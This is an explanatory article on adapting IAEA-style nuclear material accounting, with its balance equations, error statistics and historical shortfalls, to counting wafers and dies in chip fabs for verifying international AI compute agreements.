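# Nuclear-style material accounting for wafers and dies in chip fabs

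## What do nuclear inspectors count, and what is there to count in a chip fab?

Nuclear material accounting is how plant operators and governments keep track of the uranium, plutonium and thorium in peaceful use. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare these records with what they find in the plants, to give other countries grounds for believing that nobody has taken material to build a bomb. Some AI policy researchers want inspectors to do something similar in semiconductor fabrication plants (fabs), which build circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Inspectors would compare the wafers that entered a fab with the finished chips, rejects and unfinished stock, and look for a gap. If the method works, it gives a count of the AI chips a fab has made that does not rely on the chipmaker's word alone.

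No international agreement currently provides for nuclear-style inspections of chip fabs. The IAEA made its first nuclear field inspection in 1962.

### What a state declares and what the IAEA checks

The main legal basis for nuclear inspections is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. Under Article III, every party without nuclear weapons accepts safeguards, the measures by which the IAEA checks that declared nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Each of these states concludes a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) explains that such an agreement covers all nuclear material in all the state's peaceful nuclear activities, including any that the state has failed to declare.

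The five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises have a looser arrangement, in which the IAEA picks plants from a list that the state draws up. China and the United States are both among the five, so the two governments whose consent an AI agreement would most need have never had to accept comprehensive nuclear accounting themselves.

For everyone else, the duties are largely clerical. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) lists what a state must do: set up a national system of accounting and control, send an initial report, supply design information on its plants, report inventory changes and the results of each physical stocktaking, keep the prescribed records, and help inspectors do their work. States could once wait until 180 days before nuclear material entered a new plant to send its design information. Since the IAEA's board changed the rule in 1992, they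 send early design information as soon as they decide to build a plant or authorise its construction.

The operator measures the nuclear material, and the state reports the results to the IAEA, which verifies them. IAEA inspectors compare records with reports, count and measure material, take samples for laboratory analysis, check the operator's measuring system, and install seals and cameras. The IAEA handbook describes accountancy as the fundamental measure and seals and cameras as important complements.

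Material accounting also needs a starting point and an end point. The full nuclear procedures don't cover ore in a mine. They begin when uranium or thorium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment and leaves the plant or process stage that produced it. They end when the IAEA determines that the material is used up, too dilute for any relevant nuclear use, or no longer practicable to recover. A scheme for fabs would also have to define both points, and the end point would be difficult to define because a discarded chip doesn't become diluted the way nuclear material can.

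The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material in time. A significant quantity is the approximate amount from which the IAEA cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb (8 kg for plutonium). How soon counts as timely depends on how long a state would need to turn the missing material into the metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA does not promise to account for every gram, and concedes that absolute assurance is impossible. A state that expects early detection may decide not to divert material, and the IAEA lists this deterrence as an objective of safeguards but describes it as essentially impossible to quantify.

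Material accounting works at plants that inspectors know about, but it does little to detect undeclared ones. In the 1990s, undeclared nuclear material and activities came to light in some countries with comprehensive safeguards agreements. The IAEA responded with the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. A ledger of wafers and dies at a declared fab would likewise do little to reveal an undeclared fab.

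### Items and bulk material

How inspectors count nuclear material depends on its form. At a power reactor, the uranium arrives inside fuel assemblies, each with its own number. Inspectors count the assemblies and read their numbers to see whether any are missing. This is called item accounting, and a careful count has no margin of error because the assemblies are counted as whole objects.

A plant that makes nuclear fuel works with powder, and a reprocessing plant, which recovers plutonium from spent fuel, works with solutions. These materials can't be counted as separate items, so bulk accounting relies on weighing, sampling and chemical analysis. Each of these introduces some error, so even an honest operator's records seldom match the stock exactly. Inspectors call the difference material unaccounted for (MUF), and they have to judge whether measurement error alone could explain it.

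How an operator can cheat depends on whether the material is in separate items or in bulk. An operator who takes a fuel assembly can leave a dummy in its place so that the count still comes out right, so inspectors also test a share of the items. In an IAEA example, inspectors checking fresh fuel count the assemblies and then examine enough of them to have a 50% chance of detecting gross defects. With bulk material, the operator can take a little at a time and hope that each loss passes for measurement error. At either kind of plant, the operator can also falsify records, for instance by overstating how much material left as shipments or waste.

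### One wafer, from blank silicon to tested chip

Counting seems at first to be easier in a fab, since everything of interest there is an item. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains that production begins with a blank wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon that is usually 300 mm across at advanced fabs. A wafer start is the entry of a blank wafer into the production line. From then on the wafer belongs to a lot, a group of wafers that go through the same steps together, and it travels in a wafer carrier, a closed box that usually holds 25. The fab's manufacturing execution system, a software system, records where each lot is and what has happened to it.

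The fab then builds the circuits in layers. A tool coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine exposes the coating to ultraviolet light in the pattern of a master plate, the photomask. Developing the coating opens gaps in it, and etching removes the material under the gaps. The fab then washes the coating off, deposits the next layer and starts again. Other steps implant impurities that change the silicon's electrical properties, polish the surface flat, or clean it. Once the transistors are complete, the fab adds layers of metal to connect them. The sequence has hundreds of steps and can take months at an advanced fab. The tools always process the wafer whole, so all the chips on it advance together. Wafers partway through the sequence are work in progress, and a busy fab holds many at once.

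A fab scraps some wafers before they finish processing, because a tool breaks them or an inspection finds that a step has gone wrong. The share of started wafers that finish is the line yield.

A finished wafer carries a grid of near-identical rectangles called dies, each one chip's worth of patterned silicon. A die's place on the uncut wafer is its die site. During wafer test, fine probes touch the contacts of each die, and the test equipment records which dies work. The share that pass is the die yield, and the failures are reject dies. Dicing then separates the dies. The simplified account from IAPS puts testing after dicing, and dies can be tested then too, but chipmakers commonly probe the intact wafer first to avoid spending money on packaging bad dies. The order matters for accounting because testing first produces a map of good and bad sites while the wafer is still one object, before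 dicing turns it into many small loose ones.

To see how the two yields combine, suppose (with invented numbers) that a fab starts 100 wafers with 60 die sites each, finishes 95 of them, and finds 45 good dies on each finished wafer. The line yield is 95% and the die yield is 75%. Of the 6,000 die sites started, 4,275 become good dies, 300 are lost with the scrapped wafers, and 1,425 are rejects. More than a quarter of the possible output is lost without any theft.

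Finished wafers typically leave the fab for a different facility, which does the remaining testing, assembly and packaging. The simplest packaging encloses the die and connects it to the outside, but AI chips need more. For Nvidia's H100, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC mounts the processor die beside six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast memory made of stacked dies that comes from other factories. The package then goes through final testing, which includes running it at extreme temperatures and voltages to weed out weak parts. If the package fails, the processor die inside is lost too, even though it passed its earlier tests.

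Counting by components can also mislead. Two of the three H100 versions that IAPS lists ship with only five of the six memory stacks enabled, so a count of stacks would not match one based on product specifications. Some designs combine several processor dies in one package, so an inspector cannot work out the number of chips from the number of good dies alone.

All of this is item accounting, since wafers and dies are discrete objects that can be counted without weighing, and fabs commonly mark each wafer with its own code. The uncertainty is in how many of the dies work. The chipmaker or its contractor determines this, using its own equipment and test programme. A nuclear inspector can send a sample to a laboratory to find out how much plutonium is in it, but an inspector holding an untested die cannot see whether it works. Yield therefore plays roughly the same role in a fab as measurement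 error does in a plant that handles powder, because inspectors must know it before they can interpret a shortage of good chips. However, inspectors rely on the chipmaker to report the yield, whereas measurement error depends on physics and instruments.

### Why anyone wants the figure

Interest in counting chips comes from proposals to limit AI by limiting computing power. Developers train the largest models on many thousands of specialised chips, which makes the chips convenient to regulate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty of this kind. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. The treaty would confine every cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents (the computing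 capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips) to declared and monitored sites. It would also allow its governing council to cap the number of AI chips that the parties make each year. Both rules depend on a trustworthy count of new chips, because inspectors cannot notice that a chip is missing if it was never registered, and nobody can enforce a cap without knowing how many chips were made.

Existing AI chips are hard to trace because nobody counted them at the fab. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to an owning company. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. They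 argue that if an agreement could ensure every new chip was caught, the search for hidden chips would be needed only in its first days, since no new chips could reach a hidden site afterwards. New chips are also easier to find, because fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

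There are other records for exported chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes inspections in which auditors visit a data centre and match the serial numbers on its chips with those in the files of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls. This works because someone has already reported the serial numbers. When a Chinese data centre buys a chip designed and made by Chinese companies, no foreign supplier has a record of the sale.

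Published data on fabs do not show how many AI chips they make. *The chip landscape*, an analysis of 1,433 fabs by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), measures each fab by its wafer starts per month. Despite the name, this is the fab's capacity, the largest number of wafers it could process in a month. The OECD cautions that limited transparency and delayed reporting probably lead it to underestimate China's capacity. Even an accurate figure would give only an upper limit on wafers of every kind, because the measure does not account for chip type, die size or yield. Estimating the number of AI chips requires knowing what the fab printed and how much of it worked, which is information held inside the fab.

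### Who has proposed inspecting fabs

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes on-site inspections to determine the quantity and nature of the chips that a fab makes. Inspectors could estimate the most a plant could produce from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. This upper bound would expose a fab that claims to be half its real size, but would probably miss one that makes a tenth more than it declares, since output also depends on running hours, product mix and yield. Inspectors could also examine a sample of chips, perhaps midway through production, to see whether they contain the hardware features the parties have agreed on.

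Scher and Thiergart come closer to stocktaking. One measure in their long catalogue is to inspect fabs physically and monitor them continuously, using human inspectors, cameras and interviews with employees. The inspectors would check that a plant has the capacity it claims and does no unauthorised production or distribution, and they add in a brief note that the measure "includes inventory audits". Scher and Thiergart rate its feasibility as high, with less than a year of preparation, but they describe their estimates as rough and assume substantial political will throughout. The rating also covers fab inspection in general, and they give no accuracy for the count. They note that there are many details and approaches to tracking chip production, and leave them to future work.

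Under Article VI of MIRI's draft treaty, monitoring starts with fabrication and covers logic dies (the main processors), high-bandwidth memory, testing, packaging and assembly. Where tracking is not feasible, production stops until it is. Scher and colleagues cite IAEA safeguards as evidence that inspectors can follow components and precursors along a supply chain, but acknowledge that chips are a harder case because it is difficult to tell what a chip can do from its appearance. The draft leaves the definition of an AI chip and the monitoring methods to an unwritten annex. Article V counts broken and defective AI chips as working ones until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction, which is stricter than anything a fab would do for its own purposes. Whether this rule covers a die that fails at wafer test depends on how the annex defines an AI chip.

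Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements, including these three. Six include some form of chip production tracking. Three include fab inspections: Wasil and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart. Only the last two include both. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that tracking, together with controls on transfers and on fabs, would be technically sufficient to keep new chips under control, setting aside legal and commercial obstacles. They expect this because few companies make the essential parts and machines, and because production could be halted altogether if tracking fails. These are good reasons to think that inspectors could watch the right buildings, but the comparison does not test whether their counts would be correct.

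These proposals name material accounting as a measure but don't work out the material balance. Baker and colleagues, also among the six, add a layered design for checking chip accounts, but a full balance must also specify which plants share a ledger, at which points inspectors count wafers and dies, how they record scrap and work in progress, and how large a shortage they must be able to detect.

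## How does a nuclear material balance reveal a loss?

Nuclear inspectors settle these points separately for each plant, starting with the boundaries. A material balance area is a bounded part of a plant where the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves and, when necessary, everything inside. The operator takes these measurements at key measurement points, such as inputs, outputs and stores. At THORP, a British reprocessing plant, the storage pond for incoming fuel was one area, the section that cut up and dissolved the fuel was another, and chemical separation was a third (Burrows, Phillips and Milliken, 2006, *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield*). At least every six months, the operator shut the plant down and measured what each area held.

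### The balance equation

The time between two stocktakings is the material balance period. At the end of it, the operator calculates the material unaccounted for:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory that the operator measured at the beginning of the period. X is the sum of everything added since, and Y is the sum of everything removed, including waste. The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. PE is the physical inventory that the operator finds at the end. A positive MUF is an apparent loss, and a negative one is an apparent gain.

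In an invented example, a small plant starts a six-month period with 100 kg of plutonium. It receives 500 kg, ships 480 kg as product and discards 5 kg in waste, so the book inventory is 115 kg. The operator measures the stock and finds 112 kg, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg.

If the plutonium were in sealed, numbered containers that nobody had opened, the operator would have to explain that difference. The IAEA expects MUF to be zero in an area that handles only items. It treats any other result as a sign of a problem that someone should investigate, such as an accounting mistake.

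At a plant that handles powder or solution, part of the 3 kg may be measurement error. Some powder may have stuck inside the equipment, where nobody can measure it (inspectors call this holdup). A clerk may have miscopied a number, or somebody may have taken 3 kg of plutonium. The equation combines all of these into one figure, so inspectors first work out how much of it measurement error could explain.

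### How much error to expect

Sigma MUF is the standard deviation that measurement error alone would produce in MUF. To calculate it, the operator needs to separate two kinds of error. A random error changes from one measurement to the next and is as likely to be too high as too low. A systematic error stays the same over a series of measurements, as when someone has calibrated a scale slightly wrong. Shoman (2024), in *MAPIT User's Guide*, the manual for a US software package that tests accounting systems, gives the error model that the IAEA commonly uses:

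measured amount = true amount × (1 + r + s)

Here r is the random error, which is different every time, and s is the systematic error, which stays fixed until the next calibration. Suppose the operator measures n equal batches with a total weight of T. Let a be the standard deviation of r, and b the standard deviation of s. The random errors are independent of each other, so their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up, giving T²a²/n for the whole total. The systematic error is identical in every batch, so it accumulates in full and gives T²b². The variance of the total is therefore:

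σ² = T² × (a²/n + b²)

If an operator weighs 100 batches, each with a 1% random error and a 1% systematic error, the random error shrinks to 0.1% of the total because high and low readings largely cancel. The systematic error stays at 1% however many batches the operator weighs.

To get sigma MUF, the operator adds the variances of all the terms in the balance and takes the square root. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* includes a correction for the two inventories. If the operator measures both with the same instrument and doesn't recalibrate it in between, the same systematic error affects both. Because the equation subtracts one inventory from the other, most of that error cancels.

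The table below applies this to the small plant. It assumes batches and tanks of about 10 kg, a random error of 1% on each and a systematic error of 0.5%. For the waste, it assumes a systematic error of 25%, the uncertainty the IAEA expects for separate waste stores.

| Term | Amount | Random error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening and closing inventories (21 tanks) | 100 kg and 112 kg | 0.46 kg | 0.06 kg |
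| Received (50 batches) | 500 kg | 0.71 kg | 2.50 kg |
| Shipped (48 batches) | 480 kg | 0.69 kg | 2.40 kg |
| Waste | 5 kg | none assumed | 1.25 kg |
| Combined (root of the sum of squares) | | 1.09 kg | 3.68 kg |

Sigma MUF is about 3.8 kg, so measurement error alone could easily produce a 3 kg shortfall. Measuring everything in the first three rows twice would reduce sigma MUF only from 3.84 kg to 3.76 kg, while halving the systematic errors would reduce it to 2.1 kg. The waste is only 1% of what the plant received, but it adds more uncertainty than all the random errors combined.

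More frequent calibration can reduce the systematic part of the error, because each calibration brings a new error and these partly cancel over time. But calibration can only remove the error that the operator can estimate. The IAEA calls the rest residual bias.

### When a shortfall counts as a loss

Inspectors have to choose how large MUF must be before they raise an alarm. If the threshold is low, they will often accuse honest operators, and if it is high, they will miss real losses. Pillay (1989), in *Fundamentals of Materials Accounting for Nuclear Safeguards*, a training manual from Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that reducing one error increases the other.

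Inspectors commonly accept a false alarm in 5% of balances with no loss and require a 95% chance of detecting a real loss. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution, MUF exceeds 1.645 sigma in 5% of balances with no loss, so inspectors set the alarm threshold there. A loss of exactly 1.645 sigma would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement error would push MUF below the threshold as often as above it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be 1.645 sigma above the threshold. The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is therefore 3.29 sigma.

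At the small plant, the threshold is 6.3 kg and the smallest reliably detectable loss is 12.6 kg. Inspectors would have roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity (8 kg). If they wanted false alarms on only 1% of balances where nothing is missing, the smallest reliably detectable loss would rise from 3.3 to about 4 times the balance's standard deviation.

Larger plants do much worse, because the error grows with the amount of material while the significant quantity stays at 8 kg. In Physics and Society (1990), James Lovett, a former IAEA official, takes 8,000 kg of plutonium as the yearly throughput of a large reprocessing plant. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1% in closing a balance at a plutonium reprocessing plant. With one balance a year, sigma MUF is 80 kg, the alarm threshold is about 132 kg, and the smallest reliably detectable loss is about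 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities. If someone took 8 kg over the year, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, compared with 5% if nobody took anything.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reached a similar result in 1990 for Rokkasho, a Japanese plant designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. His figure was 246 kg, according to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005). Inspectors would detect a loss of that size 95% of the time, and the alarm would sound at a shortfall half as large. Lyman describes the figure less strictly, as the amount that a diversion would have to exceed before inspectors could be 95% certain that it had happened.

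The 1% is the weakest input to these calculations. The IAEA set it in the 1970s from operating experience, as a value that plants could achieve in normal conditions. It still appears in the 2022 glossary, but it isn't a measurement of any particular plant's current performance. Lovett reports that in the mid-1980s the IAEA declined to update its accountancy goal for better instruments, on the grounds that this would penalise operators for measuring well. He puts the achievable error at about 0.3%, which would reduce the detectable loss to around 75 kg, still more than nine significant quantities. To detect 8 kg with a single yearly balance, the operator would need an overall error of about 0.03%.

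### More frequent balances

If a 1% error is too large for a year's plutonium, one solution is to balance the books more often. The same plant handles about 154 kg in a week, and 1% of that is 1.5 kg. Ignoring the error in measuring the stock itself, the smallest reliably detectable loss falls to about 5 kg. Miller found that weekly balances could detect a sudden loss of 8 kg.

A full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, according to Lyman, so a plant that did one every week would have no time to produce anything. Operators instead use near-real-time accountancy, in which they estimate the stock while the plant is running. Most of the plutonium in a reprocessing plant is in buffer tanks, and the operator can calculate how much from the volume and concentration of the liquid. Lovett considers it practical to do this every few days. The accuracy of the material balance then depends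 on the accuracy of these estimates.

Frequent balances are much less useful against someone who takes a little at a time. A thief who removes 8 kg over a year takes about 0.15 kg a week, a tenth of the weekly sigma. Inspectors can add up all 52 balances so that the small losses accumulate, but any systematic error that persists through the year accumulates too. If the whole 1% error is of this kind, sigma for the sum is 80 kg, the same as for one yearly balance.

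According to a summary by Sandia National Laboratories, the statisticians Avenhaus and Jaech found that when a loss is spread over a fixed period in an unknown pattern, one balance over the entire period has the best chance of detecting it at a given false-alarm rate. Combining shorter balances does no better and can do worse. The same applies to dividing a plant into smaller areas. Avenhaus and Jaech considered only random errors, but Burr and Hamada later found that the limitation remains when systematic errors are included. Smaller and more frequent balances still help inspectors work out where and when material disappeared.

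Lovett is more optimistic. He cites an estimate by Gupta and Bicking that near-real-time accountancy could detect a loss of 18 kg in a week or 24 kg over a year, even with a 1% measurement error. He favours a statistical test that looks for a change in the slope of the running total of MUF. An instrument that always reads slightly high gives a steady slope, and a theft that begins later makes it steeper. The test works well against someone who starts stealing after a run of honest balances, but it would be far less effective against an operator who had removed the same amount every week since the plant opened, because the slope would never change. The 24 kg figure therefore looks like what inspectors could detect in favourable conditions, and it is still three significant quantities.

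### Waste entries and false records

So far the calculations have assumed that the operator measures each term independently. If the operator calculates one of them from the others, the balance stops working. Suppose the small plant doesn't measure its waste and records whatever is left over:

waste = PB + X − product − PE

With the earlier figures, the waste entry is 100 + 500 − 480 − 112 = 8 kg. The operator enters this instead of the measured 5 kg, and MUF becomes zero. If someone had taken 50 kg from the stock, the waste entry would rise by 50 kg and MUF would still be zero. The zero follows from the algebra, so it provides no evidence about where the plutonium went.

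Pillay calls this the by-difference method and describes operators using it to estimate material inside equipment that they cannot reach. The method is reasonable for running a process, but the resulting figure cannot also be used to check that process. Likewise, a fab that calculated its scrap by subtracting finished wafers from wafer starts could not use that scrap figure as a check.

An operator can also cheat by misreporting a term that it claims to have measured. The IAEA calls entries such as discards, transfers to waste and later corrections "MUF tuners", which an operator can adjust to give any MUF it likes unless inspectors verify them. More crudely, an operator can overstate the closing stock. If the small plant reported 115 kg when it held 112 kg, its books would balance perfectly.

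To catch this, inspectors measure a random sample of the stock themselves and compare the results with the operator's figures. They then scale up any difference to the whole stock and calculate their own estimate of MUF. The IAEA's formula for the size of the sample is:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

N is the number of containers, d is the number a thief would have to empty to get the amount of concern, and β is the chance that inspectors miss all the emptied ones. If 100 cans hold 2 kg each, a thief who wants 8 kg has to empty four. Inspectors must check 53 cans to have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the four. A thief could instead take 80 g from every can. Every can inspectors checked would then be short, but they would need an instrument precise enough to detect a 4% difference.

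### Three shortfalls

Large shortfalls have often had innocent causes that took years to establish. Lyman describes a plant at Tokai-mura in Japan that made reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium powders. Soon after the plant started up in 1988, its operators noticed an unusual amount of powder sticking inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium. They installed a system to measure this holdup in place, but its uncertainty was about 15%. By 1994 MUF had reached about 69 kg. Even if all of it was holdup, 15% of 69 kg is more than 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity.

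The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the gloveboxes open and recover the powder. The operator resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, a US campaign group, made the discrepancy public in 1994. The operator then shut the plant, cleaned out and replaced the old gloveboxes at a cost of $100 million, and announced in November 1996 that MUF was below 10 kg. This is strong evidence that most of the missing plutonium had never left the building. But the inspectors needed the powder to be physically recovered to establish this, because further analysis of the existing measurements would not have been enough.

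At the reprocessing plant on the same site, the discrepancy was between the estimated amount of plutonium in the incoming spent fuel and the amount that the plant measured. Inspectors call this a shipper-receiver difference. In January 2003 Japan acknowledged that it had reached 206 kg since the plant opened in 1977, nearly 3% of all the plutonium processed there. A few months later Japan revised the figure to 59 kg, attributing 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to pieces of fuel cladding and 29 kg to radioactive decay into americium.

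Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, because plutonium in cladding and waste is hard to measure. If Japan was right, the remaining 59 kg was less than 1% of the throughput. That is unremarkable by the IAEA's standard, but it is also more than seven significant quantities. Unlike the powder in the gloveboxes, most of the 206 kg was explained on paper, with the largest share assigned to a waste stream.

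At THORP, the accounts revealed a real loss. The plant dissolved spent fuel in acid and weighed the solution in two tanks that hung from load cells. From 1996, operators mixed the solution for longer, and with the tanks only partly full, to see whether this would make the accounting measurements more accurate. The extra movement caused metal fatigue that broke a feed pipe. Burrows and colleagues date the first small leak to mid-to-late 2004. The pipe broke completely in January 2005, according to World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*.

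Eighty-three cubic metres of solution leaked onto the floor of a sealed, shielded cell. Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* puts the solution's contents at 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, while Lyman gives 19 tonnes and 190 kg. On either estimate, at least 20 significant quantities of plutonium had leaked.

Several instruments should have given a warning. The level detector in the cell had been reading too low for months. Three samples from the cell floor contained uranium or plutonium, but the operators overlooked them among all the other data. Staff finally noticed a problem when the shipper-receiver difference moved outside its normal range in early 2005. They first blamed calculation errors and did not confirm that the difference was real until late March. A camera inspection found the liquid in April, and by June the operator had pumped it back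 into a tank. The accounts had correctly shown that material was missing, but not until at least eight months after the leak began, and staff needed a camera to locate it.

THORP is also a poor example of near-real-time accountancy. In 2001 the operator and Euratom, the European inspectorate, described its near-real-time system as fully operational. After the leak, the operator said in its own review that the accounting system was not designed to track material in close to real time. Lyman calls the earlier claim a bluff. At the least, the case shows that an accounting system can exist for years without anyone acting quickly on its results.

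### The dispute over large plants

Miller concluded in 1990 that the IAEA could not meet its own detection goals at large plants handling plutonium in bulk. Fifteen years later, Lyman found little improvement. He argues that the theft of one bomb's worth of plutonium would be so catastrophic that no undetected loss is acceptable. If inspectors cannot meet this standard, he argues, governments should question whether reprocessing can be safeguarded at all. He would also accept more false alarms in return for better detection, as airports have done since the September 2001 attacks. Accepting more false alarms would help only modestly at a plant where sigma is ten times the amount of concern.

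Lovett agreed in 1990 that safeguards at reprocessing plants were not effective, but thought they could be. He blamed politics more than technology, and complained that the IAEA saw little need to improve a system it already considered effective.

The IAEA acknowledges in its glossary that when a plant's throughput or stock is very large, the probability of detecting a diversion hidden in MUF is low. It answers that inspectors can also rely on seals, cameras and other monitoring. This is a reasonable defence, since an ambiguous shortfall is less worrying if inspectors have good evidence that nothing left the building. But at the largest plants, much of the assurance then has to come from the monitoring, and sigma MUF does not measure how reliable that monitoring is.

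Rokkasho was the most advanced attempt to combine these measures when Lyman wrote, but he had seen no report claiming that the IAEA could meet its detection goals there. Members of the team that developed its safeguards said the most important factor in their success was open and full cooperation between the IAEA, the state and the operator. Lyman objects that inspectors most need safeguards to work where they cannot count on that cooperation.

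## How would the same balance be drawn up for wafers and dies?

A fab could use the same balance equation as a nuclear plant, with wafers and dies in place of kilograms of plutonium. Nobody appears to have published a full version. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. For the physical inventory listing, an itemised record of what a plant holds, Krawec's equivalent is a list of the hardware in a data centre. The illustrative ledger below does something similar for a fab, with invented figures because real ones for single fabs are hard to find. The OECD relies largely on commercial providers' estimates for its fab data, and its agreements with them limit what it can publish about individual firms.

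### Four balance areas

For a plant that makes nuclear fuel, the IAEA suggests three balance areas: a store for incoming material, the process and a store for the product. This separates disagreements over deliveries from losses in the process. It also keeps large stocks out of the process calculation, which makes a small process loss easier to notice.

A fab would need a similar division, with an extra area because the product changes form after it leaves the line.

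| Area | What enters | What leaves | Stock to count | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wafer store | Deliveries from wafer suppliers | Wafers issued to the line, returns to suppliers | Blank wafers | Wafer |
| Production line | Wafer starts | Finished wafers, scrap | Work in progress | Wafer |
| Wafer test and dicing | Finished wafers | Good dies, reject dies | Wafers awaiting test or dicing, dies awaiting shipment | Wafer, then die |
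| Packaging and final test | Good dies | Working packages, failed packages | Loose dies, part-built packages | Die, then package |

Every entry, exit and stock in the table is a key measurement point. When a wafer or die moves between areas, the operator would record it once as it leaves and once as it arrives, and the two records should match.

The production line is a single balance area even though it contains most of the work. A modern fab has more than 1,400 steps, according to *Why traceability matters* (2026), a blog post by Siemens, which sells tracking software. A fab that finishes about 10,000 wafers a month therefore carries out about 14 million wafer-steps monthly. States do not report movements inside a balance area to the IAEA, and a fab could follow the same rule. Inspectors would then receive about 20,000 entries a month, covering starts, finished wafers and scrap. They would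 need the detailed history only of wafers that went missing.

The IAEA also lets a state divide an area further for its own purposes, as long as the outer measurement points stay the same. A fab could add an internal count after the transistors are complete and before the metal wiring begins. This would help locate a loss without changing what inspectors receive.

### From wafers to dies to packages

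A nuclear plant can weigh plutonium in grams throughout the process, but in a fab the unit of count changes at dicing, when one wafer becomes dozens of loose dies.

Nuclear accountants' procedure for moving the contents of one batch into another fits dicing quite well. The operator makes two entries at the same time, a decrease for the old batch and an increase for the new one. Cain, Kovacic and colleagues (2018) describe this in *Nuclear Safeguards Reporting System Requirements Specification*, which covers how software should produce the IAEA's reports. At dicing, the operator would enter a decrease of one wafer and an increase of 60 dies, and put the wafer's code on both entries.

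Sixty is a reasonable number for a large AI processor. The H100's processor die has an area of 814 mm², and a common approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is:

N ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the die's area. The formula divides the wafer's area by the die's, then subtracts an allowance for the incomplete dies around the edge. With d = 300 mm and S = 814 mm², N is about 63. Inspectors could count the sites on one wafer instead of relying on this approximation, because the design fixes the number of sites.

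The unit changes again when the packager mounts the dies. Nvidia's H100 package holds one processor die and its B200 holds two, so 1,000 good dies make at most 1,000 H100s or 500 B200s. The packaging ledger has to record which dies went into which package, including packages that fail.

### Three reports, and the records a fab already keeps

States send the IAEA three kinds of accounting report. The inventory change report lists each receipt, shipment and loss. According to Cain and colleagues, every entry gives the date, the sender and receiver, the measurement point, the name of the batch and the number of items in it. The state must send the report within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change happened.

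A fab's manufacturing execution system already logs most of this information. Tools in 300 mm fabs commonly follow E90, a standard for tracking individual wafers that the industry association SEMI first published in 1999. A tool sends a message when it starts or completes a wafer. *Sub Material Tracking E90*, a manual from the software supplier Critical Manufacturing, explains how those messages trigger the entries that track the wafer in and out. For an inventory change report, the fab would select the entries that record when wafers are started, completed or scrapped.

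The physical inventory listing itemises every batch present on the day of the stocktaking. The fab's equivalent lists each lot with its carrier and wafer codes. But a list printed from the software only repeats the book inventory, so the operator needs to check it against the wafers.

Tools already do part of this checking. When a carrier arrives, the tool detects which slots hold wafers, and either the tool or the factory's software compares the result with the expected pattern. Critical Manufacturing's *Naming and Report Conventions* lists the cases in which the carrier must wait for the factory's software, including a failed reading and a wafer in an abnormal position. A slot reading shows that a wafer is present but not which one it is, so a full count also requires reading the code on each wafer.

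The operator of a nuclear plant can shut it down for a stocktaking, but the operator of a fab with months of work in progress would be very reluctant to stop production. The fab operator could instead count the stock as of midnight, the convention the IAEA uses, by reading each carrier when it next reached a tool and fetching any carriers sitting in storage. The operator would then correct the total for wafers that had started, finished or become scrap since midnight.

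The material balance report sets out the balance equation for the period, and the fab's software could calculate it from the other two reports.

Some of the fab's categories would need changing. E90 gives each wafer a final status at each tool, and SEMI's *Standards New Activity Report Form*, a proposal to revise the standard that a SEMI committee approved for work in June 2026, quotes the definitions. A wafer is "lost" if it has broken or if someone has removed it from the tool. A tool operator can treat these cases alike because the wafer is gone either way. Material accounting must separate them, because a broken wafer leaves fragments to check, while a removed one may still be intact. The scrap record would have to include the cause and the location of the remains.

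### One month on the production line

Suppose that every product wafer on the line carries the same AI processor, and that the fab's books for one month are as follows.

| Production line | Wafers |
|---|---|
| Opening work in progress | 30,000 |
| Started | + 10,000 |
| Finished | − 9,600 |
| Scrapped | − 250 |
| Book inventory | 30,150 |
| Found at the count | 30,140 |
| Missing | 10 |

The opening figure implies that a wafer spends about three months on the line. When a line runs steadily, the average time equals the number of wafers in progress divided by the rate at which they pass through (Little's law), here 30,000 divided by 10,000 a month. At 1,400 steps, each wafer averages roughly 15 a day.

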